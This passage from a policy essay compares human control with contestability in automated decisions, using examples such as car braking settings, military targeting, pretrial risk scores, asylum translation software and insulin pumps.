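The totals are equal, but pedestrians are safer with the first setting and people in cars with the second. Even if the totals differed, someone would have to decide how much a broken leg matters compared with a dented bumper and a sore neck. This question should be debated publicly, and there are months to do so before the cars go on sale.

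To take part, people need to know more than why a car braked. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that they also need to know why an organisation developed and deployed the system. A pedestrian could then object that the manufacturer chose the cautious setting because drivers complained about false alarms.

The rules must also remain open to change. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) regard a choice that nobody can revisit during a system's life as ordinary design rather than human correction of the system. A consultation before launch would be a weak form of contestability if the manufacturer could not update the brakes later.

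People need records to challenge a decision after the event. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, whose decisions people can contest only if the system keeps an audit trail. Systems can keep records even when they act quickly. For example, a car can store what its sensors detected while it brakes.

Secrecy and irreversibility are more serious obstacles. Civilians under a flight path cannot dispute targeting rules that an army keeps secret, and compensation cannot help those who are killed. The parliament of the country that fires the weapon could debate the rules on their behalf, and oversight before, during and after the weapon's use gives it several opportunities to do so. But the people most at risk usually cannot vote in that country.

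### Control over decisions that can wait

Ideas about control developed for weapons and cars are also useful for non-urgent decisions, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrated with hiring software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) pairs tracking and tracing with the legal right to human intervention in automated decisions, because that right does little if the person who intervenes has no real influence.

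The book describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that shows why a right of appeal may not be enough even when decisions are not urgent. Participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial and made decisions about them, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. A person made every decision, and there was no emergency. In a real court, a right of appeal might have helped some of the defendants, but it would not have shown the court that the score was influencing its judges in this way.

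The asylum refusal is a harder test because the applicant has strong formal rights. An office might use translation software for interviews that confuses two words in a regional dialect, so that applicants from one valley seem to contradict themselves about who attacked them. The tracking condition requires the outcome to depend on whether a person is in danger, but here it depends partly on the person's dialect. The tracing condition requires someone to know that the software handles the dialect badly and to accept responsibility for relying on it.

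A single applicant might never discover the fault. A lawyer could argue on appeal that the applicant had been consistent, lose because the transcript showed otherwise, and have no reason to suspect the translation. Testing the software on recordings from the valley would help every applicant from there, including those who never appealed.

### The operator and the person affected

Both unified frameworks give the power to act mainly to people who work with the system. The template by Gaube and colleagues is meant to list the people "directly interacting with, using, or affected by" the AI, but the hiring example lists only the hiring manager. In that example, a rejected applicant whose accent confused the transcription software has no way to see the transcript or ask for another look. In the head-scan example, patients' claims are one of several signals that might prompt a regulator to act.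 Herrmann wants organisations to tell outsiders about interventions that affect them, but leaves the interventions themselves to users.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that even research critical of human oversight usually focuses more on the professional who operates the system than on the person or group it affects.

Whether or not a decision is urgent, control helps the operator do the job well, while contestability gives the affected person a claim on the operator's attention. Timing therefore does not explain the difference between them. Amsterdam's parking inspector can cancel a fine before anyone sends it, but the car's owner can only object later, although neither is in a hurry. In an urgent case, a ship's crew can stop its gun, but the people in an aircraft that the gun has wrongly identified as a missile can do nothing.

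Automated insulin delivery is an exception because the overseer is also the patient. Someone who feels shaky while the display shows a normal blood sugar level can prick a finger to check, then override the pump without having to persuade an official. The driver of a car that brakes too late is in a partly similar position, but a pedestrian in front of the car cannot override it.

People also seem to respond differently to contestability and human oversight. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an earlier study in which the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. This is no reason to drop oversight, since a procedure can seem fair and still produce wrong decisions. But an organisation shouldn't expect people to feel fairly treated just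 because an employee they never meet has checked the software.

Gaube and colleagues' three layers could include affected people with little change. In the real-time layer, a person could ask for a pause whenever the decision can wait. Complaints could go to the people in the systemic layer who can change the rules, and someone in the compliance layer could be required to answer them. Fast decisions would leave no time for a pause, so the complaints and the duty to answer them would matter more. If each layer also included a comparison of the time required and the time available, one framework could describe all five decisions in the table, though each decision would still need separate deadlines.

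A single framework would also need a rule for disagreements between the operator and the person affected. Patients can reasonably have the final say over their own insulin, but drivers can't have it over the electricity grid, because other people depend on the same supply. An asylum applicant needs a decision from someone independent of the office that refused the claim, but most of the overseers in Gaube and colleagues' examples work for the organisation that uses the AI.
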